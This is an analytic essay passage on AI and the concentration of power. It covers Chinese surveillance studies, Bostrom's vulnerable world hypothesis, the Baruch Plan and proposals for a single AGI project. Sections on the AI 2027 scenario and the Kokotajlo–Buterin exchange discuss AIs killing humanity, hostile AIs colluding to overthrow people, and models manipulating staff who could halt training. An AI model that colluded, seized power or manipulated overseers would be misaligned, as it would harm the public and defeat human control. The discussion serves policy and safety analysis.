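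Coups are rare in established democracies. Forethought attributes this largely to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. If so, this record is a poor guide to what would happen once machines had replaced the soldiers. If one developer's AI had designed most military robots, those robots could share a flaw that would let someone hack thousands of them at once.

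A would-be dictator might simply remove any safeguards, and this objection is harder to answer. Forethought replies that other powerful people could resist, and that many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The first reply depends on rivals still being strong enough to resist, so it is least convincing where power is already concentrated.

### What surveillance has already changed in China

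Nobody can yet measure the effects of robot armies, but economists and political scientists have measured what happens when a government gets better at watching people, a job that once needed large numbers of police and informers. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that a dictator who does not know which citizens would organise a protest buys off moderate opponents with services everyone can use, such as clinics and farm support, so that they do not join the organisers. Once he can identify the organisers, arresting them is cheaper than providing those services.

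Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield, a police system that links population databases with identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on the blacklist books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures (groups of counties) had finished the first phase by 2005. The government later added street cameras, beginning with 660 pilot counties and districts. Xu compared changes in places with a system to changes in places without one.

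| Outcome | System | Difference in places with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | First phase | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
| Recorded political detentions | Cameras | About 0.1 more per county per year, against an average of 0.13 |
| Hospital beds | Cameras | About 2% fewer |
| Grain output | Cameras | About 5% lower |
| School pupils and welfare centres | Cameras | No clear difference |

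Xu describes the rise in detentions as almost a doubling, which comes to about 60 more recorded detentions a year across all the pilot counties. Welfare and farm spending also grew more slowly in places with the first-phase system, but did not fall. The shortfall was larger than the extra security spending, which suggests that officials were not just moving money from one budget to the other.

The evidence on repression is stronger than the evidence on services. The spending figures end in 2007, only two years after the first phase, and grain output is a rough measure of what a government provides. The extra detentions in the pilot counties had also ended by 2017. The police may have already jailed most of the active dissidents, or people may have learned to hide, but Xu could not tell which.

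Chinese police forces bought facial recognition partly in response to protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched purchases between 2013 and 2019 with records of local unrest, and found that police bought more of it in the quarter after unrest. Places that expected trouble bought more, so simply comparing protests in places with and without the technology would not have isolated its effect. The study instead used the weather, which affects whether a protest takes place on a given day. In an average prefecture, weather that favoured protests led to more of them. This effect was about a quarter smaller in prefectures with a stock of police AI one standard deviation above the average, and about half as large in those that had also bought many cameras.

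Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by banks, schools and hospitals, which counts against the idea that these places were simply better run. The estimate for AI without cameras is imprecise, and Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's stability rests mainly on AI. They also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology and that more of the new recruits worked at desks, which is modest evidence that AI was already replacing officers on the street.

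*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, reached a similar result with more detailed data. It located cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared them with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone discouraged protests only within about 200 metres, and some protests seem to have moved a little further away. The city-level result is a correlation, but it fits the earlier finding that the technology works more by identifying organisers than by making people feel watched.

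Rulers may also lose less goodwill by monitoring people digitally than by using human informers. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a survey experiment with more than 500 Chinese students. Both methods discouraged people from taking part in civic life, but digital monitoring did less damage to their trust in each other and in the government.

### Police AI since 2023

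These measurements all concern databases, cameras and face matching, and most of the data predate language models that can read messages and write reports. Evidence on the newer tools is mostly descriptive. *O estado de vigilancia impulsionado por IA da China* (2026), the Portuguese edition of a *Journal of Democracy* article, reports that police in Chinese cities increasingly work in command centres, and that language models are taking over from human officers in coordinating units. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (2026) describes documents showing that a Chinese company, Geedge Networks, is developing tools to estimate people's "political risk" from their internet use, location and phone records before they have taken any public action. OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026).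 The users' promotional material said the results could go to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests abroad.

Democracies use related tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that several American police departments have bought systems that predict crime, and argues that AI contributes to surveillance mainly by greatly reducing the money and labour it needs.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that AI will produce a perfect police state. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime, and is right 99% of the time. It will catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Officers must then either ignore the alerts or waste time and anger the public by chasing them. Citizens also change their behaviour to avoid detection, and local officials falsify data. In 2022 officials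 in Henan reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest, and protests spread across China that November.

The arithmetic is right, but the alerts are less of an obstacle if AI can also investigate them. A second check that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes would cut the 10,000 to about 100. In practice the mistakes would often be related, so the reduction would be smaller. The risk of angering innocent people is a better argument, but that risk restrains only a ruler who still needs their cooperation.

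Anastasopoulos and Lian report that Iran's AI cameras, installed to catch women who broke the dress code, failed to stop millions of people from joining protests in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and more than 30,000 people may have died. It still needed thousands of people willing to shoot, a job that robots could do without being recruited or persuaded.

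### A ruler who does not need the population

Loyal machines would protect the public better than soldiers do in some ways. They would not extort money at roadblocks or run away as the Iraqi army did at Mosul. They would also ease the guardianship dilemma, in which an army strong enough to defend a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, so a ruler would have less reason to keep the army too weak to repel invaders. But machines that could not mutiny also could not refuse to fire on a crowd, so the public would lose protection from whoever controlled them.

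The controller would also have less reason to protect people. Olson's ruler keeps people safe because safe people produce more for him to tax. In the earlier example, a ruler who keeps half of output spends 25 on protection. Suppose machines take over half of all production, and that half does not depend on whether people are safe. Each extra unit spent on protection then adds half as much to output as before, and the ruler does best by spending only about 6. If machines take over nine-tenths of production, he does best by spending 0.25. He would still have reason to guard the data centres and power stations that the machines need.

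Forethought compares this to the resource curse, the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to be less accountable than those funded by taxes. Political scientists disagree about how strong the tendency is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian.

Oil states also show that a ruler who does not need taxes may still look after people. Qatar and Kuwait tax their citizens very little and give them generous health care and schooling. AI could make an economy so rich that good public services would cost its ruler almost nothing, and a ruler who cared only slightly about the people might then pay for them. But most residents of both countries are migrant workers, who get much less and whom the state can replace and deport. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling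 family has kept much of the oil money and most people have remained poor. Gulf rulers may also be generous partly because they fear a revolt, and that motive would weaken if machines could put one down.

### What could still restrain such a ruler

A ruler with robot guards would still depend on whoever built them. If a company can secretly make a military system loyal to itself, the ruler has to fear the company as earlier rulers feared their generals. He might buy from several suppliers and have them watch one another, much as dictators have done with rival armies and secret police. The people who repair the machines and run the power stations could also go on strike, though only until he replaced them. Few countries make advanced chips, so most rulers would depend on foreign suppliers, who could cut off chips and software updates. A ruler who controlled the whole supply chain, or led the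 country that did, would be much harder to restrain this way.

Other armed states would still threaten a ruler who had replaced his soldiers, police and officials with AI, but that would give him a reason to defend his territory and machines, not necessarily the people living there. Designers could also build AI that refuses to help with a coup, but someone would have to stop a determined ruler from changing it.

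People would have the most bargaining power before AI had fully replaced soldiers, police and officials. Ingesson and colleagues found that conscription helped men win the vote only while the state was at war and using them as soldiers. If the same holds for AI, people would have to secure limits on a ruler's power while he still needs their work, taxes and military service. Europe's experience after conscription suggests that such limits can outlast the need that produced them, but European governments never stopped depending on their citizens altogether.

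## Is one controller of the most dangerous technology safer than many?

An army of obedient machines threatens the public because one person could command it, but other technologies could be dangerous because too many people could use them. If any angry individual could destroy a city, one well-guarded owner of that power might be safer than thousands of owners, even if nobody fully trusted that owner. The argument is stronger here than when Hobbes made a similar one about swords and muskets, because a village can survive a neighbour's first attack with a sword.

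### An urn with a black ball

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Nearly every ball so far has been white, for useful inventions, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only states have managed it. In that world, physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and no government could have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction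 whatever the punishment. That would be more than 8,000 people in today's population.

His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If technology keeps developing, he suggests, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody has good grounds for confidence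 that it is false.

| Type | How the disaster happens | Bostrom's example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by striking first | Nuclear weapons that let a surprise attack disarm the enemy | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing a little harm | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
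| 0 | An invention has a danger that nobody noticed | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution, if everyone who could run the experiment shares it |

Bostrom considers other remedies and finds that none would work in general. He argues that ending all research would itself be a catastrophe. Better screening or education might halve the number of people who want mass destruction, but he guesses that this would cut the risk of a Type 1 disaster by only 5% or 10%, because some technologies would need only one such person. Restricting materials works for weapons that need uranium, but it would not work for a weapon made from common materials such as glass.

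Preventive policing would mean stopping nearly every attack before it happens. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the wearer's hands and surroundings and alerts an official, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that at $140 a person each year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. Global governance would mean an institution that could compel any state to obey in an emergency, perhaps with its own nuclear arsenal. By his argument, one dominant superpower could do the same job. He also argues that governments cannot wait for a black ball to appear, because building such systems takes years and they might have only days of warning.

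Bostrom does not conclude that governments should build any of this. He warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because a bad ideology or interest group might capture it and never let anyone try an alternative. He also limits his case to acts that almost everyone condemns, such as destroying a city, but nothing in the technology would enforce that limit. The Chinese police used the Golden Shield's identity checks to stop petitioners from travelling, and a tag that recognises bomb-making could also recognise leaflet-printing.

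Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to catch. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of those who would destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence about terrorists, but if he is even partly right, a more oppressive Panopticon would create more attackers. Ćirković also proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance, so that governments can steer away from the dangerous ones. That would help only if the map identified those technologies without teaching people how to make them.

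### How the number of holders changes the risk

Suppose 100 governments, companies or groups hold a dangerous technology, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that all 100 get through one year safely is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. Over ten years, it falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The risk of at least one catastrophe in ten years is therefore about 63%, although each holder alone looks very safe.

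If 100 holders each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing serious harm in a given year, a single controller would be as dangerous as all of them together only if its own yearly chance of causing comparable harm were about 9.5%. It would be safer even if it were 90 times as likely as each holder to cause that harm. In general, if n holders each have a yearly chance p, the matching chance for one controller is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

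| Situation | Ten-year risk | Yearly chance at which one controller is equally dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 100 holders, independent, 0.1% each | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10 holders, independent, 0.1% each | 9.5% | 1% |
| 100 holders who can only fail together | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 holders, with defences that stop nine attacks in ten | 9.5% | 1% |
| 100 holders, with defences that halve the remaining risk every year | 18% | 2% |

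The 63% chance of a catastrophe depends on the holders failing independently. If they all ran the same software with the same hidden flaw, they would fail together or not at all, and that chance would be far lower, though the catastrophe would probably be worse. Holders also affect one another's behaviour. Fear of retaliation may make each more careful than it would be alone. In Bostrom's Type 2a cases, by contrast, each new rival gives the others another reason to strike first, so each holder's 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe would rise as the number of holders grew.

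The comparison also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. A hundred holders, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, would cause one every ten years on average. If a single controller could do ten times as much harm as any one of them, because nobody could resist it, its expected harm would equal theirs at a yearly chance of about 1%. But if any small group could end human life, a brutal but stable monopoly might be less bad. Time matters too, because people can later take the technology away from some of 100 holders but may never be able to remove a monopolist. A 1% yearly chance of catastrophe adds up to about 10% over a decade and about 39% over fifty years.

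The first row also assumes that defence never improves. Vaccines, software repairs and stronger buildings reduce the harm a given attack can do, whoever the attacker is. If they halved the risk every year, most of the danger from having many holders would come in the first few years, and the case for a monopoly would be weaker.

Nobody knows the true value of p for any technology of this kind. The longest record comes from nuclear weapons. Since the end of 1945, nuclear powers have held them for roughly 500 state-years (one state holding them for one year) without a nuclear war. If every state had a 0.1% yearly chance of starting one, the chance of no war over that period would have been 61%. At 0.5% it would have been about 8%. The record is compatible with 0.1% or almost any lower value, and luck may explain some of it. There is far less evidence about a sole owner. The United States was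 the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and the only nuclear attacks occurred in the first weeks of that period. They came at the end of a world war, so they are weak evidence of how a monopolist would act in peacetime, but they do show that having no rival does not guarantee restraint.

Bostrom's argument for a single controller is strongest for technologies that anyone could use, because thousands of holders would together pose more risk than a single controller plausibly could. It is much weaker for technologies that need a government's resources, because one careless controller could easily pose more risk than ten careful holders combined.

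### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed giving control of atomic energy to a single world authority. A group of experts under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted the scheme, which the U.S. State Department published as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the experts thought inspecting national programmes would not be enough. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the mines, refineries and plants that could supply material for a bomb, and to give countries only weaker fuel for their power stations.

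President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, partly because Congress trusted him. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch instead demanded swift and certain penalties in the speech reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He left much of the mining and refining to private companies, but the authority would still own or manage every activity that endangered world security. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, because he believed it could recognise cheating only if it knew more than anyone else. It would also spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, so that no country would hold a decisive share if the system collapsed. Even so, he thought a country that seized a plant on its own soil might have a bomb within a year.

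Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | A world authority controls dangerous materials and plants | Countries agree to ban atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end, once the controls work | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment for cheating | Penalties fixed in advance by treaty | Penalties under each country's own laws |
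| Veto in the Security Council | None for violators | Stays in place |

Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, so under the ordinary rules the Soviet Union could have blocked its own punishment. Baruch made the veto his main objection to the Soviet position. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the veto mattered much, because the only real way to punish a great power was to threaten war, which the other countries could do without a vote.

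The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch's plan began with a survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States kept making bombs. Washington could have learned where Soviet resources were and then withdrawn, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, complained that Moscow had only two cards in the negotiation, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan asked Moscow to give up both at the start.

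Moscow had other reasons to refuse. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers. Foreign inspectors would have opened up a closed society and learned which factories to bomb. The Soviet Union and its allies were also a minority in the UN, and the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, expected that any international controller would in practice be American. In public Stalin endorsed "strict international control", but the Wilson Center's account warns against reading this as a sign that he wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report that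 included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

American officials did not want the plan badly enough either. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration had stopped hoping for an agreement and was negotiating for its propaganda value. Many officials expected the American monopoly on the bomb to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1948 that the Russians used axle grease where Americans used fine lubricating oils. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Together the two countries had more than 100 warheads that year and more than 10,000 ten years later.

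Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They think clearer policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Moscow to attack, and the two governments already distrusted each other over Poland, Germany and Iran. They still find it remarkable that the country with the monopoly seriously considered giving it up. Fear of the bomb, a recent world war and organised scientists made a radical idea respectable for about a year, but support then faded quickly.

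Some Americans wanted to keep the monopoly by force. Several generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. But the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners did not know where to aim them. A war would also have let the Soviet army overrun much of Europe. The arithmetic compares many holders with one controller already in place, so it leaves out the danger of establishing that controller. A 10% chance of a catastrophic war on the way to a monopoly would cancel the monopoly's ten-year benefit over ten independent holders.

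Nuclear weapons are only a loose comparison for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies build AI, that it already has wide commercial uses, and that its dangers are less visible than those of a nuclear explosion. They also judge that outsiders can check nuclear programmes more easily than AI programmes. Any treaty on AI chips would still face the problem of who must reveal secrets first.

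After the plan failed, governments settled for narrower controls. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes how the UN dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952 and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency began partial measures in 1957. It suggests that a single monopoly may be far less feasible than targeted enforcement. Nuclear history supports this up to a point. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. Partial measures worked in part because bomb material is very hard to make, so they would do much less against Bostrom's bomb of glass and metal.

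### A United Nations army

The idea of a world monopoly returned in 1961, this time for all major weapons. John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin met in Washington, Moscow and New York between June and September (United Nations, 1961). Although East Germany, a Soviet ally, began building the Berlin Wall during those months, the United States and the Soviet Union published joint principles for "general and complete disarmament" on 20 September, which the London Nuclear Warfare Tribunal's *McCloy-Zorin Accords* (1961) reprints.

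Under the principles, states would give up their armies in balanced stages and keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for order at home. They would also provide soldiers for a UN peace force. Inspectors from a new international organisation could go wherever they needed to, and no state could veto their visits. The two governments had therefore accepted in principle inspection without a veto, which Baruch and Gromyko had argued over fifteen years earlier.

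The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on what inspectors could look at. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* notes that Zorin accepted all of the American draft except a sentence that would have let inspectors check the weapons each side kept, as well as those it destroyed. The Soviet Union called this spying. The United States replied that counting destroyed missiles proved nothing if nobody could count the rest. NZPA-Reuter's *Agreement On Aim Of Arms Talks* reported that diplomats saw the statement as a major breakthrough, even though the two powers could not agree on how to resume general talks or who should take part.

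In 1962 negotiators in Geneva discussed a draft treaty, according to a United Nations report from that year. The American outline would have strengthened the UN force until no state could challenge it. The Soviet Union wanted Western, communist and neutral countries to share its command equally, which would have let each group block action against itself. No treaty followed. Two days before McCloy and Zorin published their principles, Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld had died in a plane crash on his way to ceasefire talks over the Congo. The UN already had nearly 20,000 troops there, and the Soviet Union accused him of using them for the West and refused to help pay for them. Since the two blocs could not agree on who should direct those troops, they were unlikely to trust either side with an army that nobody could resist.

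A working UN force would have protected countries from invasion, but it would have left some people exposed to their own governments, each of which would have kept enough armed men to control its population. Rummel's figures on killings by governments suggest that many people were in more danger from their own government than from invasion.

### Making everyone harder to harm

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others released in April 2025, describes companies building superhuman AI by 2027. In its darker ending, American and Chinese systems combine into one AI, Consensus-1, which kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons.

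Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin (2025) objected in *My response to AI 2027* that the AI 2027 scenario lets the leading AI gain almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. He pointed out that the same scenario has AI curing cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover prairies with factories by 2030, he argued, the second strongest could put air filters and sensors in buildings by then.

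Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that hunt down all the wolves. Bostrom's Panopticon is the second kind, because it tries to find attackers before they act. Buterin fears that a powerful AI could capture such a system and turn it against the people it was meant to protect. Air filters and well-written software make attacks less likely to succeed, and nobody can use them to arrest a critic. He claims that an AI which already holds a strong position would hesitate to attack if the attack might partly fail, though he does not think these defences would defeat a hostile superintelligence outright.

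He names three preconditions. Local authorities, whether people or AI, must run physical security, so that the leading AI does not command every police force and drone defence. The leading AI must also be unable to hack all those defences at once. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves, so he wants people to have AI loyal to them on their own devices. The first condition depends on choices governments make in the next few years, and he thinks they could fail it just by all relying on one company, such as Palantir.

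Buterin accepts that AI could make his approach impossible. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, that if every company's AI improves at the same steady rate, the leader keeps the same proportional lead, but a sudden leap could let one company take everything before its rivals catch up. He supports slowing AI down and thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware may be the least intrusive way to do it.

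### Robot armies and colluding machines

Kokotajlo (2025) replied within a day in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that armour is better where it works, but noted that societies deal with murder by hunting murderers because they cannot put everyone in body armour. He also thought power would already be too concentrated when the defences were needed. He expected a trustworthy AI to lose if it were six months behind a hostile one. He would feel more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader and at least one had an AI that people could trust, but he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

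Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups, replied that a six-month lead matters less if factories and robots take years to build. He saw this as a reason to oppose a single AI project, since rivals would have time to use their own systems for defence. They disagree largely about how quickly software advances can be turned into physical power.

A harder objection is that local defences are not enough to win a war. France might have a power grid that no AI could hack and air that no virus could spread through, and still lose to an army of robots from the combined factories of the United States and China. Buterin's conditions could prevent a quick massacre without preventing a conquest. To answer this, he would have to argue that several independent armed forces survive inside the largest countries too, perhaps because governments buy military AI from competing suppliers.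 The US government might well do that for ordinary commercial reasons. But a government racing its rivals would be tempted to merge the suppliers, and if it trusted its AI, it would see little reason not to.

AI systems from competing suppliers might not stay independent. In the same exchange, Lukas Finnveden, another co-author of the coup paper, argued that several hostile AIs would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Companies train their systems with similar methods on similar data, so the systems could share flaws and aims. If the systems of a hundred holders secretly cooperated, they would in effect be one controller that nobody chose, and having many holders would no longer protect the public.

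AIs that colluded against humans would have to fear betrayal, much as officers fear informers before a coup, because an AI that informed on the others might get a better deal from humans than its share of the spoils. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, objected that humans could neither enforce nor check a bargain with a superintelligence. That seems right for AI far beyond human ability. But people could still examine systems only somewhat more capable than themselves, with the help of other AI, so the threat of betrayal might deter some plots. Rivalry between AI systems could therefore protect the public most in the years before superintelligence.

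Kokotajlo and Buterin disagree less about monopoly than their exchange suggests. Both reject the idea that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and hope it behaves well. Kokotajlo wants states to regulate AI jointly, through an arrangement he compares to the UN Security Council. That would give a few governments a veto over each other, which is safer than a single controller but leaves everyone outside the group dependent on them.

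### Disease, software and drones

How far defences can replace hunting for attackers depends on the threat. For airborne disease, Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, quick detection of infections by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these could cut transmission 18-fold. A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so it would be hard for even measles to spread.

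The fourfold figure has some support. In a hospital experiment in Lima, published by Rod Escombe and colleagues in 2009, guinea pigs breathed air from a tuberculosis ward. About 35% of those breathing untreated air became infected, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps cleaned the air. But nobody has shown such a reduction across a city, where people also meet on buses and in kitchens. If each of Buterin's three measures reached only half of transmission, the combined reduction would be about threefold, and a measles patient would still infect four to six people. Buterin also concedes that his figures do not cover mirror life, hypothetical bacteria made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Even imperfect filters would help against natural epidemics, so they are worth having even if nobody ever attacks.

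Buterin is most optimistic about software, because a developer with a good bug-finding AI can search code before releasing it, while an attacker has to wait for the release. He worries about a period in which only attackers have such tools. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, automated security systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. Repairs also have to reach the machines that people use, and hospitals and water companies often run old software for years. An attacker needs only one out-of-date computer, so a local authority that installs its updates late would fail Buterin's hacking condition even if perfect software existed. The argument over giving defenders the strongest AI first is largely about this delay in installing repairs.

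Drones are the hardest of the three to protect people from. People cannot stay indoors all the time, and a defender near the target may have only seconds to react, so a distant central command is little help. Ukraine defends against Russian long-range drones with a network of nearly 10,000 cheap microphones, mobile gun crews and, more recently, interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each and target drones worth tens of thousands. On the night of 7 September 2025, Russia launched 810 drones and decoys. Ukraine reported that it had stopped 747, but more than 50 still struck. A 92% success rate would protect most of a population from a small attack, but far fewer people from one a hundred times larger.

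Ukraine's experience also supports both sides of the argument about robot armies. Its defences, many of them local, helped prevent the quick conquest that Russia, a much larger enemy, planned in 2022. But the defenders worked under a national command and depended on foreign money, components and intelligence, so a town defending itself alone could not have done the same.

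## Should one government-led project hold the strongest AI and its computing power?

National armies have one command, but most governments buy their weapons from several competing companies. Some proposals would centralise AI further by putting the strongest models and the chips that train them inside one project that a government runs or directs. Most of these proposals aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental task.

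### Three designs

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* contains the best-known proposal. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before all others. The commission did not specify who would run or oversee the programme. Its reliance on contracts suggests that companies would keep their own data centres, so the programme might not be a single project. *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race*, by a freelance journalist, argued that the commission had only "threadbare evidence".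 The commission's summary lists AI among many industries that Beijing subsidises, which is weak evidence that China is racing to AGI.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a project under the US government's direct control, without taking a position on whether it should exist. The government might not need to nationalise any company, because the Defense Production Act lets the president compel firms to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. He could use these powers to reserve enough chips to prevent anyone else from training a comparable model. It is disputed whether he could do this without Congress or the courts.

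Any technical worker in this project could stop a training run by telling a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model so that it could not manipulate them. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the longest from a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give the board legal power to forbid training a larger model or using it inside the project. The technical teams would have to persuade a supermajority of the board that each new stage was safe before it began.

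In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The members would commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, build a computing cluster in the United States and train a model on it. If that worked, they would repeat it with each new generation. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Companies outside the partnership could still train smaller models, and licensed firms in member countries could adapt the partnership's model and sell access to it.

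| | The commission's programme | Hastings-Woodhouse's project | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | Unspecified, probably the contractors | Unspecified, but the government controls them | The partnership, which later sells them on |
| Who commands | Unspecified | The US government, and the president can halt training | The US government, after consulting allies and companies |
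| Who oversees | Unspecified | A board with powers from Congress, auditors and a risk team | Congress, the courts and allies who can withdraw |
| What rivals could still do | Speed up their own programmes, spy or sabotage | Steal the model, threaten force or reach AGI first | Accept American dominance, make a deal or use coercion |

Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project came first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. The national project came first only on security, and last on peacefulness and resistance to misuse. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and the allied project's first place on resistance to misuse assumes that allies could restrain Washington, although they would probably have no vote under his plan. They could leave, and the Netherlands, Taiwan and South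 Korea could withhold equipment or chips. But Belfield doubts that Asian allies who depend on American military protection would go that far.

### What governments had done by late 2026

No Western government had merged its leading AI developers by late 2026, and private companies still trained the strongest American models. In November 2025 President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which links the Energy Department's laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. His order compared the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's but left the companies separate. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed agreements to work with the mission. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five large data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which companies and researchers would share. China's leading models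 also came from several competing companies.

### Would one project slow the race?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examined the case for centralisation in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* They use the term to mean combining the existing Western projects, nearly all of them American, or shutting down all but the leader.

A company that pauses to test a dangerous model may lose customers to one that does not. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allows the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer overtakes it. A single project would remove this pressure among Western developers. Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain to be smaller than it looks, because governments can regulate separate companies, and companies also compete to seem safe by publishing safety research and examining each other's systems. Regulation would reduce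 the pressure only if governments passed and enforced good rules, and Davidson and Hadshar list failure to do so among the ways they could be wrong.

The effect of a single project on the race with China is harder to predict. A project a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still finish first, so a bigger American lead could allow more caution later. Merging the five largest US developers at the end of 2025 would have given one project about 3.5 times the compute that OpenAI used. But OpenAI's compute quadrupled that year, so the merger would have equalled only about 11 months of its growth. The gain would be smaller still in practice, since much of that compute serves customers.

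Davidson and Hadshar expect China to respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal American models. They also worry that a government that had justified the project as a race would find it hard to stop. The original Manhattan Project supports this concern. The United States started it out of fear of a German bomb, but when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no significant bomb programme, only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience.

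### Would it keep models from thieves?

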